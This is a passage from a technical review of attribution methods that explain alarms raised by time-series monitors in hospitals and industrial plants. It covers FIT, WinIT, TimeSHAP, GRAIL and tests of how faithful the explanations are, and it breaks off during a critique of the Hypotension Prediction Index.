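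A simple statistic, which ranks a result by how strongly such values are associated with death, reached 52%, and its confidence interval overlapped heavily with that of the new method. For one patient with presumed sepsis, a version of the statistic that also considered changes picked a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%. The oxygen level had not changed, and Hardt and colleagues suspect that it ranked high because ventilated patients often have a level of 100%. Integrated gradients picked low urine output and two blood pressures that were only somewhat low but had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74 mmHg.

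These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. They can't establish that the explanations are faithful to the alerts, because one model raised the alerts and separate models produced the explanations, a limitation that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge.

### FIT: which new reading accounts for the shift?

FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, scores the readings that have just arrived. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, measure how far the prediction moved in the latest step and how much of that movement remains unexplained if only one of the new readings is known:

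$$I_S(t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here p_t is the monitor's current prediction, p_{t−1} is the previous one, and p_{t−1,S} is the prediction from all the old readings plus the new reading of signal S. The sum runs over the outcomes, failure and no failure. The KL divergence is zero if two predictions are the same and grows as they become more different.

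To obtain p_{t−1,S}, the software must fill in the other new readings using a generator, a second model that has learned how the signals usually continue and which signals move together. The generator draws several sets of plausible values, the monitor runs on each completed window, and the software averages the outputs.

Suppose the rise from 0.30 to 0.70 in the table happened in one step, and the generator predicts that each signal will stay where it was. The first divergence is 0.34. If the software keeps the new reading of B and fills in A, the output is still 0.70, so nothing remains unexplained and B scores 0.34. If it keeps A and fills in B, the output is 0.30 and A scores 0. FIT therefore attributes the rise to B. If the two redundant pressure sensors from the previous section both became abnormal in the same minute, FIT gives each the full score, where occlusion gave each zero, because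 either reading is enough to explain the alarm.

The score is harder to interpret when new readings pull in opposite directions. For example, a falling blood pressure alone might have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.98, but a reassuring blood test in the same minute held it at 0.70. FIT gives the blood pressure −0.24, because 0.98 is a worse approximation of 0.70 than 0.30 is. The reading that pushed the risk up then looks as if it did not contribute to the rise. Developers could show the probability p_{t−1,S} next to the score to prevent this misunderstanding.

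FIT also assigns low scores to slow deterioration. If B raises the log-odds by the same 1.7 in 40 equal steps instead of one, its scores add up to less than 0.01 instead of 0.34, because for small steps the divergence shrinks with the square of the step size. An operator would see a probability of 0.70 but scores near zero throughout. Tonekaboni and colleagues recognize that gradual trends and delayed effects need a comparison over a longer period and a generator that predicts several steps ahead.

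### WinIT: effects that arrive later

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, developed such a method, WinIT. It asks how a reading at time a affected the prediction at a later time b. Because successive readings of a signal are largely redundant, WinIT removes the signal from a to b, then from a + 1 to b, and subtracts:

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b.$$

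The quantity i(S) with limits a and b is the size of the change in the prediction at time b when a generator replaces signal S from time a to time b. For the newest reading, a = b and the second term drops out.

Suppose a voltage spike at 14:00 raises a machine's failure probability from 0.30 to 0.70 at 14:02. Removing the voltage readings from 14:00 on would return the 14:02 output to 0.30, a change of 0.40. Removing only those from 14:01 on would leave it at 0.70, a change of 0. The 14:00 reading's score is the difference between these changes, 0.40. The 13:59 reading scores 0 because removing the readings from 13:59 on also changes the output by 0.40. For a given b, one signal's scores add up to the effect of removing its whole recent stretch, because the intermediate terms cancel. An operator can therefore see both the voltage's total effect and which minute mattered.

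Leung and colleagues tested WinIT, integrated gradients and FIT on artificial series of 240 readings, in which the outcome changed two steps after the first spike in one signal. On average, WinIT ranked that spike first, integrated gradients third, and FIT about 168th. When the outcome changed without a delay, FIT also ranked the spike first. WinIT's performance depended on a window long enough to cover the delay, and its running time grows in proportion to the window's length. If a blocked filter takes twenty minutes to heat a motor, for example, the window would need to cover at least twenty minutes.

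The published method then averages a reading's effects over all predictions in the window, typically ten in the tests. This average is a poor choice for a live alarm. At 14:02, only three predictions have been made since the spike, with effects of 0, 0 and 0.40, so the average is 0.13. If the effect stays at 0.40, the average reaches 0.32 by 14:09, although the reading is the same. An alarm display should use the separate scores for the current prediction and leave the average for later investigation.

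### Dynamask and TimeSHAP

FIT and WinIT need a good generator. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, uses simple averages instead. The software gives each reading a mask value m between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it with an average of nearby or earlier values of the same signal. The software then adjusts all the mask values together to make this loss small:

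$$\text{loss}(M) = \text{error}\big(F(X), F(X_M)\big) + \lambda_1\,\text{size}(M) + \lambda_2\sum_{i,t}|m_{i,t+1}-m_{i,t}|.$$

X_M is the partly replaced window. The error term preserves the prediction, the size term limits how many readings the mask keeps, and the last term discourages abrupt changes between neighboring time steps. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) applies the method to clinical records and uses a simple moving average of earlier values to make the result easier to interpret.

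With that replacement, Dynamask behaves much like an explanation of the rise. If signal A in the table has been steady for the whole window, its past average equals its present value, so the mask can drop A without changing the model's output and keep only B. If the software replaced dropped readings with the average patient's, A would probably stay in the mask. So whether Dynamask explains the level or the change depends on what replaces the dropped readings.

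Dynamask's mask is nearly binary, as Leung and colleagues point out, so it marks important readings but doesn't rank them well. On one artificial dataset, its average rank for the important readings was 80 if ties counted in its favor and 180 if they counted as average. WinIT's was 85 either way. Dynamask's penalty on abrupt change also makes the mask tend to highlight long stretches. This suits a slow pressure loss, but it can blur or remove a one-minute voltage drop that caused the alarm.

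TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues introduced in 2021, computes Shapley values for events. An event is everything recorded at one time step, so the nitrogen window has 30 events instead of 120 readings. Exact values would still take 2³⁰, or about a billion, runs, so the software merges older events. Moving back from the newest event, it splits the window into a recent and an older part and computes the Shapley value of each, which takes four runs per split. Once the older part's value falls below a set tolerance, the software treats that part as a single event. If the last nine minutes remain separate, there are ten events in total, and exact values take 1,024 runs. TimeSHAP can also score signals, and then individual readings within the most important events and signals.

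Pruning saves little computation when the distant past matters, as with a bearing that has been heating up for hours. It can also hide two old events with large opposite effects, since their combined value is near zero. TimeSHAP normally compares events with an average event, so it explains the level of risk. To explain the rise instead, developers could use the values from the operator's last check as the baseline, as Hardt and colleagues did.

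### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods report better results than earlier ones, but they were tested on different datasets, so it is hard to say which is strongest. These methods explain single predictions rather than changes. The most practical for alarms may be TimeX++, from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. They criticize Dynamask and similar methods because masking can produce unrealistic windows. TimeX++ trains one network to produce masks and another to turn the kept readings into a complete, realistic window that leads to the same classification. Most of the computation happens during training, so when an alarm sounds, a single pass through the first network produces the mask, whereas Dynamask has to fit a new mask each time.

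*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) explains an alarm with a small set of learned patterns instead of scores for readings, and it needs only the monitor's outputs. This might suit an engineer who thinks in patterns such as "pressure falls, then recovers" rather than minutes and values, but someone has to check what each pattern means. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into the model, so a hospital could not add it to a monitor it has already bought. It reportedly identified influential time points 11% better than other methods on seven datasets, and its real-world tests included machine faults. Its scores cover time points rather than signals, though.

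### Can the map arrive with the alarm?

The work needed to explain one alarm on the nitrogen generator, with four signals over 30 minutes, is roughly as follows. The counts assume that FIT uses ten generated samples and that WinIT uses three samples and a ten-minute window.

| Method | Needs | Work per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from the last check | Gradients, time of the last check | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
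| FIT, newest minute | Model outputs, generator | 42 runs |
| WinIT, current prediction | Model outputs, generator | 121 runs |
| Dynamask | Gradients | A new fit, often hundreds of runs and gradients |
| TimeSHAP, ten pieces | Model outputs | 1,024 runs plus pruning |
| TimeX++ | Trained mask network | 1 pass |

If one run takes 5 milliseconds, WinIT needs about 0.6 seconds and TimeSHAP about 5 seconds, not counting the time to generate samples and prune. Either is fast enough for a monitor that updates every minute, and certainly for P-WIN. The software can also run many windows in parallel, and it needs to explain only the windows that raise an alarm. With 550 signals, however, the same WinIT calculation takes 16,501 runs, or more than 80 seconds if they run one after another. A monitor with that many signals could first score groups of related signals and then examine only the highest-scoring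 group.

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe FIT as capable of real-time explanation, and these counts support that. The generator is often the more demanding requirement, since engineers must train it on the hospital's or plant's own data and retrain it when equipment changes. A generator trained on few examples of failing pumps may also fill in poor values during an alarm.

### When the existence of a reading raises the risk

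Hospital data arrive irregularly, and a monitor may receive a pulse every minute but a lactate result only twice a day. Hardt and colleagues gave their network three inputs for each test: its value, a flag showing whether it took place, and the time since the previous event. They set the value to zero if there was no test. Without the flag, the network could not tell a missing result from an average one, which is also zero after rescaling.

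A flag that marks whether a test was done can predict deterioration by itself, because doctors order tests when they are worried. The measured values can also reflect treatment. Hardt and colleagues found that a lung volume of 500 ml per breath, which is normal, was associated with high risk. Only patients on a breathing tube had this measurement, and staff often set the ventilator to exactly 500 ml for the more serious cases.

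Suppose a flag recording that a lactate test was ordered adds 1.2 to the log-odds, and the normal result subtracts 0.3. A display that combines them would show a normal lactate raising the risk by 0.9, which would rightly seem strange to a nurse. Two separate entries, "lactate test ordered: +1.2" and "result: −0.3", would explain the increase and show that the score partly reflects the staff's own concern. Software that computes the scores must handle the flag deliberately, because replacing the value but leaving the flag on compares the patient with one who had an average result, while switching off both compares her with one whose doctor saw no reason to test.

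The baseline of Hardt and colleagues keeps all the tests at their actual times and changes only the values. If the monitor's risk estimate has risen from 0.30 at the last check to 0.70 now, but would be 0.45 had every new test repeated the old value, the map's scores add up to 0.25. The other 0.15 of the rise comes from the passage of time and the fact that new tests were done, and the map omits it. A display should show this remainder, or the nurse will think that the map explains the whole rise.

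Gaps in industrial data can also be informative, since a pump's controller may stop reporting because its power supply is failing. If software fills the gap with the last reading before the monitor runs, copies of that reading occupy many cells in the window, and the map shows its influence at times when nothing was measured. Each map should mark which cells hold actual measurements, and an occlusion test should remove all copies of a reading together.

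### Why maps flicker

Successive maps can differ sharply while the patient or machine barely changes, partly because the monitor's window moves. If a monitor reduces the weight of past readings by 10% per minute, a pressure drop has only about a third of its original influence ten minutes later, so its cell becomes paler even if the pressure is still low. The map correctly shows that the drop has less influence, but an operator may mistake the paler cell for a sign of recovery.

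Attribution can also switch between redundant signals. In the two-sensor example from the previous section, the log-odds were −3 + 4·max(a, b). If a is 0.95 and b is 0.94, integrated gradients gives all the credit to sensor A. If the values are reversed a minute later, all the credit goes to B, although the probability is 0.69 both times. The Shapley values change only from 1.92 for A and 1.88 for B to 1.88 and 1.92, and a combined score for both sensors would not change.

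Random sampling adds more flicker. Leung and colleagues found that averaging more than three generated samples did not significantly improve WinIT's performance, but that result is an average over many series, and a single map can still be unstable. If the outputs for plausible replacements vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, an average of three is typically off by about 0.06, enough to reorder readings whose scores are 0.20 and 0.25. With 100 samples, the error is about 0.01. Developers can easily check for this by computing the map several times for the same window, since any difference between the maps comes from the method.

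The monitor's output may itself be unstable. Hardt and colleagues tried attributing each change in predicted risk to the latest result, but the attribution scores were noisy. They retrained the network with an extra penalty on changes between successive outputs, proportional to the sum of (p_t − p_{t−1})². This removed much of the noise and kept the general shape of the risk curve, but lowered its absolute values. A hospital that did the same would have to reset its alarm threshold and check that sudden deterioration still triggered an alarm in time.

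Averaging the last few maps is simpler, but new evidence then shows up late, and the average can hide that the basis for the alarm keeps changing. It seems safer to keep displaying the map from the moment the alarm sounded, labeled with its time, and let the operator request a new one.

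## Do the maps identify the readings the monitor used?

A map that stays steady from minute to minute can still highlight readings the monitor did not use. Researchers cannot tell which readings a network used by looking at its thousands or millions of weights, so they test the map indirectly. They either plant a known signal in artificial data and check whether the map highlights it, or replace the readings the map ranks highest and check whether the monitor's output changes. Nearly all the experiments below used networks that classify a finished recording rather than warn of a future failure, so they show how the attribution methods behave in general, not how well they would work on a particular hospital or plant monitor.

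### What the two tests can prove

For a planted-signal test, researchers fill windows with random background values, then raise certain cells in one class of windows and lower the same cells in the other. They train a network to tell the classes apart. If it classifies new windows correctly, it must use some of the altered cells, because nothing else distinguishes the classes. A map that mostly highlights other cells is therefore wrong. But a map that highlights only half of the altered cells may be right, since the network may need only half of them. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that were altered, and recall is the share of altered cells that the map highlights. Low precision is therefore strong evidence against a map, while low recall is much weaker evidence.

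A removal test can be run on a real monitor with real data. Suppose the nitrogen generator's monitor outputs 0.80. The output falls to 0.30 when software replaces the ten highest-ranked readings, but only to 0.75 when it replaces ten readings at random. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked readings influenced the output. However, the replacement values can distort the result. If the software writes zeros into a pressure signal that never comes near zero, the monitor receives a window unlike any in its training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Ismail and colleagues mention a proposal to retrain the network on the altered data. This makes the altered windows familiar, but the retrained network is not the monitor that raised the alarm.

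Removal tests are also unreliable when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example, two pressure sensors both read abnormal, and replacing either one leaves the output unchanged. A test that removes one sensor at a time would therefore give a lower score to a map that marks both.

### The right moment but the wrong signal

Ismail and colleagues combined the two tests in a 2020 benchmark. They crossed ten arrangements of planted cells with seven kinds of background series to make 70 datasets. Each window had 50 signals and 50 time steps. In some datasets, the planted cells formed a box that covered more than 35% of the window. In others, they covered less than 5%, to imitate a rare anomaly. They reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%.

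The researchers had generated the data themselves, so they could replace readings with new values from the same background process and keep the altered windows realistic. They also removed readings until a set share of the total score was gone, instead of removing a fixed number, because scores often fall so steeply that the tenth reading in a ranking may matter far less than the first.

The benchmark covered ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and approximate Shapley values. The three main types of network were LSTMs, which read the time steps in order and keep a memory of earlier ones; temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which slide pattern detectors along the series; and transformers, which use attention to relate time steps to each other. Most methods found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly every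 signal, whether or not it carried the planted pattern. An engineer with such a map of the nitrogen generator would learn that something happened at 14:02 but not which signals were involved, because the pressures, the oxygen concentration and the flag would all score high. With P-WIN's 550 variables, a nurse would still have to check almost all of them.

On LSTMs, removing the highest-ranked readings hurt accuracy about as much as removing readings at random. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, so a hospital whose monitor is an LSTM may gain little by switching attribution methods.

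The two tests also ranked the methods differently. The methods whose highlighted readings caused the steepest loss of accuracy when removed usually had the lowest precision and recall. A developer who had run only the removal test would have picked some of the worst maps. This happened even with realistic replacements, so strange windows alone are unlikely to explain it.

The same methods produced good maps when an ordinary image network processed the whole window as a picture, or when a TCN received only one signal. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from combining time and signals in one input, but they do not identify the exact mechanism. They warn against treating every time series as a picture, because doing so often makes the network less accurate.

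Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time and signals separately. Let R(X) be the map that some existing method gives for window X, and let X⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same window with every signal at time t set to zero. The relevance of time t is the total change in the map:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,s}\left|R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X^{(t)})\right|.$$

For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, the software then masks one signal at a time and adds up the changes in the map in the same way to get that signal's relevance. A reading's final score is the relevance of its time step times the relevance of its signal. Suppose the original map shows pressure and oxygen equally dark at 14:02. If that minute has a relevance of 2, and masking pressure changes the map by 0.9 while masking oxygen changes it by 0.1, pressure's new score is 1.8 and oxygen's is 0.2.

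With gradients on a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect map) from 0.33 to 0.40 when the planted box stayed in the middle of the window, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when the box moved from one window to the next. Even after rescaling, the maps highlight many cells that carry no signal. Rescaling also requires more maps. For a 30-minute nitrogen window with four signals, if five minutes pass the threshold, the software needs 1 + 30 + 5 × 4 = 51 maps instead of one. This adds little time with gradients, but a lot with methods that already take seconds per map.

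### Patterns that no single reading contains

A planted box suits a saliency map because the evidence is in particular cells, but much industrial evidence is in the pattern across many readings. A damaged bearing, for example, may vibrate at a different frequency from a healthy one, and frequency can only be measured over a series of readings.

Schröder and colleagues (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested saliency maps on artificial series built from sine waves. In four experiments the class depended on a short, distinctive shape somewhere in the series. In six others it depended on the dominant wave's frequency, amplitude, or phase (how far the wave is shifted in time). A convolutional network learned these wave properties well, with 96% accuracy on frequency and phase and almost 100% on amplitude. Yet the maps for these six experiments, including those from integrated gradients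 and KernelSHAP, were not interpretable. The researchers ran similar experiments on a predictive-maintenance dataset, the bearing recordings of Case Western Reserve University, where three networks reached accuracies of 98.2% to 99.9%. Such high accuracy is not a reason to trust the maps, because the sine-wave results show that a network can classify almost perfectly and still produce unreadable maps.

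These maps may even be faithful. If a monitor responds to frequency, nearly every reading in the window contributes a little, so an evenly shaded or striped map could be correct. A planted-signal test can't check this, because there are no planted cells to compare the map with. Slow trends raise the same difficulty. If pressure falls steadily for half an hour, the fall is spread across the whole period, and a score for each minute doesn't show whether the monitor responded to the pressure falling or to its being low.

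Schröder and colleagues suggest treating an unreadable map as a hint that the evidence isn't in individual moments. The engineer can then compare the recording with a similar one from the other class. In their experiments, such comparisons correctly showed the difference in peak height or phase. Developers who know in advance which pattern matters can also calculate it and give it to the monitor as a separate input, such as "vibration energy near 120 Hz", so that it gets its own score. But a plant that has bought its monitor can't add inputs to it.

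### The same event at another place in the window

Each time a monitor recalculates, the latest pressure drop sits a little further back in its window. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested whether maps still rank the readings in the same order after such a shift. They took five real datasets with one signal each, including electricity demand and heart traces. They placed each recording at the start, middle and end of a larger frame of four signals, filled the rest with noise, and trained each network on all three versions. They then compared how the maps for the three positions ranked the recording's own readings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

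Average agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.95 for LSTMs, depending on the dataset and attribution method, and from −0.11 to 0.48 for TCNs and transformers. The LSTMs' agreement was high because their maps gave the highest scores to the last time steps, wherever the recording was in the frame. On one electricity dataset, an LSTM's maps had an agreement of 0.94, but when the recording was at the start of the frame, the top-ranked positions covered only 4% of the recording. A transformer's occlusion maps on the same data had an agreement of −0.05 but covered 83%.

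Low agreement doesn't prove that a map is wrong either, because a network may use an old pressure drop differently from a recent one. Balestra and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing only the order of the scores. But the order could also change legitimately if the network relies mainly on the most recent readings.

A second experiment changed the order in which the signals entered the network. The order carries no meaning, so each signal should keep its scores when its position changes. For TCNs and transformers, this often didn't happen. But Balestra and colleagues trained a separate network for each order, and separately trained networks can rely on different readings even if both are accurate. Some of the disagreement between the maps may therefore correctly reflect a real difference between the networks.

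### A removal test can work for one class only

Removal tests usually produce one average score for all windows. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that this average can conceal a test that works for one class and fails for the other. They replaced readings in two orders, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked, and recorded the probability of the predicted class after each step. Their degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

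$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(q_k^{\text{lowest first}} - q_k^{\text{highest first}}\right).$$

Here q_k is the probability after step k, and m is the number of steps. A good map gets a positive score, because replacing its top readings damages the prediction sooner. A useless map scores about 0. Comparing the two orders also corrects for some of the damage that any replacement would do.

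On FordB, a set of engine recordings with two classes, the better attribution methods had mostly positive scores spread over a wide range for one class. For the other class, the scores clustered around 0 with all of the usual replacement values the researchers tried. Baer and colleagues suspect that the network associates certain replacement values with a class. If the network classifies a flat stretch of zeros as class 0, replacing the most important readings of a class 0 window with zeros won't change the prediction, however good the map is.

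To expose such gaps, they subtract half the difference between the two class scores from the average. The classes here had equal numbers of windows by design, so the result is the lower of the two scores. On the related FordA dataset, one network's occlusion maps averaged 0.205 with zeros as the replacement, and the adjusted score was about 0. The maps must therefore have scored about 0.41 for one class and about 0 for the other.

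When failures are rare, the consequences depend on which class responds to a removal test. Suppose the test scores 0.41 for one class and 0 for the other, as on FordA, and 2% of the windows precede a failure.

| What the replacement looks like to the monitor | Score on failure windows | Score on uneventful windows | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.41 | 0 | 0.01 |
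| A failure | 0 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the maps may explain failures well, but the average suggests they are worthless. In the bottom row, the average is excellent, but the test provides no information about the windows that set off alarms. On a sample with equal numbers of both classes, the adjusted score would be 0 in both cases, so it would indicate an imbalance but not which case applies. Over all windows, only 2% of which come before a failure, the adjusted score would be about −0.20 in the top row and 0.20 in the bottom row, so the score would be higher where the test provides no information about alarms. If operators see maps only with alarms, developers should report the score for alarm windows separately. If that score is near 0, they should try another replacement before concluding that the map is at fault.

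The choice of replacement can even reverse the result. On Wafer, a dataset of semiconductor sensor readings, the same network's occlusion maps scored 0.278 when Baer and colleagues replaced readings with zeros and −0.204 when they used random noise. The maps' ranking of the readings therefore looks informative when tested with zeros but misleading when tested with noise.

### Readings that predict each other

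Neighboring readings of one signal are usually similar, so when a monitor uses a recent reading, a map might credit a similar older one that the monitor ignores. The July 2026 preprint *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that standard methods make this mistake. Its experiments use forecasting formulas with only two readings instead of trained alarm monitors. This is a severe simplification, but it removes the main doubt about planted signals, because the formula shows exactly which readings the model uses.

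Let x₁ be the older reading and x₂ = δx₁ + ε the newer one, where ε is random noise. The first model uses only the newer reading, f₁ = βx₂, so x₁ should score 0. The second uses both, f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, so x₁ should get a nonzero score. The preprint's proof measures how far the expected output moves when somebody learns only the value of x₁:

$$E[f_1 \mid x_1] - E[f_1] = \beta\delta\,(x_1 - E[x_1]).$$

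This is generally not zero, even though f₁ ignores x₁, because the older reading helps predict the newer one. The preprint concludes that SHAP fails on autocorrelated data, in which past values predict later ones.

Its own experiment doesn't support this. KernelSHAP gave x₁ a score of 0.00 in the first model and 0.42 in the second, both correct. This is probably because people normally run KernelSHAP in the interventional version described earlier, which replaces a missing reading without regard to the others, while the proof concerns a conditional score. Autocorrelation is therefore a poor reason to reject SHAP altogether. Some other methods did fail, including ShapTime, which also adapts Shapley values to time series and gave the ignored reading a score of 1.27.

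A third model produced more errors, by the preprint's count. Suppose x₂ always equals δx₁ exactly, and let

$$f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The bracket is always zero in realistic data, so f₃ gives the same output as f₁. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients still both gave x₁ a score of 0.20, because they also evaluate combinations in which the two readings disagree. The preprint treats this as a mistake, which seems too strict for a failure monitor. If x₁ and x₂ were two pressure sensors that normally match, the bracket would measure their disagreement and would affect the output if one of them broke. A plant engineer would want to know beforehand that the monitor reacts to this disagreement. But the score of 0.20 is a distraction when explaining an alarm that sounded while both sensors worked.

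FIT and WinIT, which use a generator to fill in realistic values, gave x₁ a score of 0 in all three models, even though x₁ has a real influence in the second. Dynamask gave x₁ a score of 0.01 in the second model, which the preprint counts as a success. But the preprint counts the same score as an error when another method gives it to the ignored reading in the first model. The verdicts on methods with scores this close to zero are therefore arbitrary.

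### GRAIL: regions instead of readings

Several of these problems come from treating each reading as separate evidence and replacing it with something unrealistic. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both causes. It scores named regions of a signal. In a heartbeat, these are the parts that cardiologists already distinguish: the P wave, when the upper chambers activate; the QRS complex, the sharp spike of the main pumping chambers; and the T wave, when those chambers recover. GRAIL describes each region with a few features, such as its level, trend, spread and peak, so a trend can get its own score, which isn't possible with a grid of single readings.

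To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value for it, by default from recordings of normal cases. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model of random curves, then generates a new stretch of signal that has the required features and joins up with the readings on either side. If S is the set of features that keep their real values, the value of S is the average log-odds over many such stretches:

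$$v(S) = E_\omega\big[z\big(x'(S,\omega)\big)\big].$$

Here x′ is the reassembled signal, z is the monitor's log-odds and ω stands for the random draws. The scores are Owen values, a form of Shapley values that keeps the features of one region together, so that their scores add up to the region's score. When the software restores a feature to measure its effect, it reuses the same random draws, because a different curve from the generator could also change the log-odds.

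Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a region's score and the change in the model's output when they removed that region. They removed each region in two ways. Realistic removal regenerates the region as GRAIL does, while artificial removal splices in values that need not fit the signal. The results for GRAIL and for static WindowSHAP, which computes Shapley values for fixed blocks of time, depend heavily on which type of removal is used.

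| Dataset | Recordings tested | GRAIL, realistic removal | WindowSHAP, realistic removal | GRAIL, artificial removal | WindowSHAP, artificial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | 30 | 0.872 | −0.298 | −0.184 | 0.548 |
| Heartbeats | 100 | 0.828 | 0.625 | 0.374 | 0.506 |
| FordA engine sensor | 24 | 0.864 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| Wafer | 24 | 0.542 | 0.020 | −0.079 | 0.157 |

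On the synthetic series, GRAIL looks excellent and WindowSHAP misleading under realistic removal, but WindowSHAP ranks above GRAIL under artificial removal. Each method does best when the test removes evidence much as the method itself does. Menadjiev and colleagues describe this as teaching to the test and report results for both kinds of removal for that reason. Under artificial removal, GRAIL leads on none of the six datasets, and on heartbeats eight of the twelve other methods score higher. These results don't support the paper's claim that GRAIL still wins on real data under its competitors' own kind of removal.

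Realistic removal avoids spliced signals, which a monitor never receives in use. But its generator fitted the synthetic series, where GRAIL scored 0.872, worse than any other dataset, because it produces smooth curves and the background of those series was independent noise. The two kinds of removal disagree less on heartbeats, which the generator fits much better. In a monitor with several signals, the generator also rebuilds each signal separately, so it can create the same impossible combinations of oxygen concentration and flag as simpler replacements.

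The measure is biased toward occlusion maps because it removes one region at a time and compares the effect with the region's score, and that effect is itself an occlusion score. Plain occlusion with the same regenerated signals would score almost perfectly. For the two redundant pressure sensors, a map that gives both sensors 0 would score higher than the Shapley values, even though the Shapley values are more useful to the operator.

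The samples are small, with 20 to 100 recordings per dataset, and the results are not very stable. In the researchers' later runs on other samples of the synthetic series, GRAIL scored 0.62 to 0.66 under realistic removal instead of 0.872. That would still put it well ahead of WindowSHAP in that column, so the reversal between the two columns would remain.

GRAIL did best on heartbeats in which cardiologists had marked the regions. When the software had to find the regions itself, its score under realistic removal fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below WindowSHAP's 0.625. Pumps and compressors have no agreed equivalent of the QRS complex for experts to mark. The named features also can't reproduce a region exactly, so GRAIL scores the remainder separately. On the FordA engine data, with the default generator, only 18% of the total score went to named features. An engineer would learn which stretch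 of the signal mattered, but little about what in that stretch made it matter.

GRAIL is also slow, taking about 18 seconds per heartbeat. In a test with fewer random orders, going from one heart signal to three raised the time from 2.4 to 94 seconds, so GRAIL is too slow for data with as many variables as P-WIN's 550. A faster version uses a network trained to predict GRAIL's scores and takes milliseconds, but the paper gives two different faithfulness scores for it on heartbeats, 0.556 and 0.776.

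GRAIL can also score facts that don't change during a recording, such as a patient's age, on the same scale as the signal. To test this, Menadjiev and colleagues gave a network three extra inputs with known roles in a synthetic dataset. The average GRAIL score was 0.50 for an input that acted as a shortcut to the answer, 0.39 for an informative one, and 0.06, indistinguishable from zero, for an irrelevant one. They then examined a network that detects a thickened heart muscle from heart traces, age and sex. In 25 of 40 cases, age had a larger score than any part of the trace. Replacing only the age with a typical value changed the log-odds by 1.15 on average, which supports this result. A map of the heart trace alone would not have shown the influence of age, so a cardiologist looking at a dark QRS complex would have had no reason to suspect it.

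## What have explanations revealed about real hospital and industrial alarms?

Researchers know which readings carry the signal in artificial data because they planted it, but with a real alarm they have to find out another way. The clearest finding so far about a commercial alarm concerns the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anesthesiologists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. It came from comparing the index's output with a single input, without any saliency map.

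### An index that follows the blood pressure

Edwards Lifesciences makes the Hypotension Prediction Index, software that reads the pressure wave from a thin tube in the patient's artery and outputs a number between 0 and 100 every 20 seconds. The alarm sounds when the index reaches 85. The failure class is hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over the heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers, Hatib and colleagues, used 23 features of the wave, chosen from more than 2.6 million candidates, to predict hypotension 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

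The index closely follows the current mean arterial pressure (MAP), although a hospital might expect it to pick up subtle changes in the wave before the pressure drops. *Hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (Mulder and colleagues, 2024) compared the index with MAP alone in 100 patients having noncardiac surgery. The rank correlation between the index and the MAP at the same moment was 0.99, according to *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025). Ranking the moments from highest index to lowest would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them from lowest MAP to highest. In other studies in that review, the index reached 85 at a MAP of about 71 to 73 mmHg.

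Sensitivity and specificity depend only on which moments trigger the alarm. If the index and MAP ranked moments identically, every threshold on the index would have a matching threshold on MAP, and the two alarms would sound at the same moments. At 0.99, this is nearly true. In the 100 patients, the positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for an alarm at a MAP of 72 mmHg.

Mulder is an author of both the study and the review, so the review isn't an independent check. But other groups have found the same thing. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* examined intensive care patients whose blood was being filtered by a machine. MAP accounted for about 98% of the variation in the index. During correct alarms the MAP averaged 63.4 mmHg, so the pressure was typically already too low, which a nurse could have seen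 on the ordinary display. The typical patient had 41 alarms an hour, of which 23 were false.

### How the choice of training windows favored MAP

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, traced the problem to how the developers selected their data. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* (Szrama, Gradys and colleagues, 2024), windows that preceded hypotension could have any MAP, but other windows had to have a MAP above 75 mmHg.

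The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows precede hypotension.

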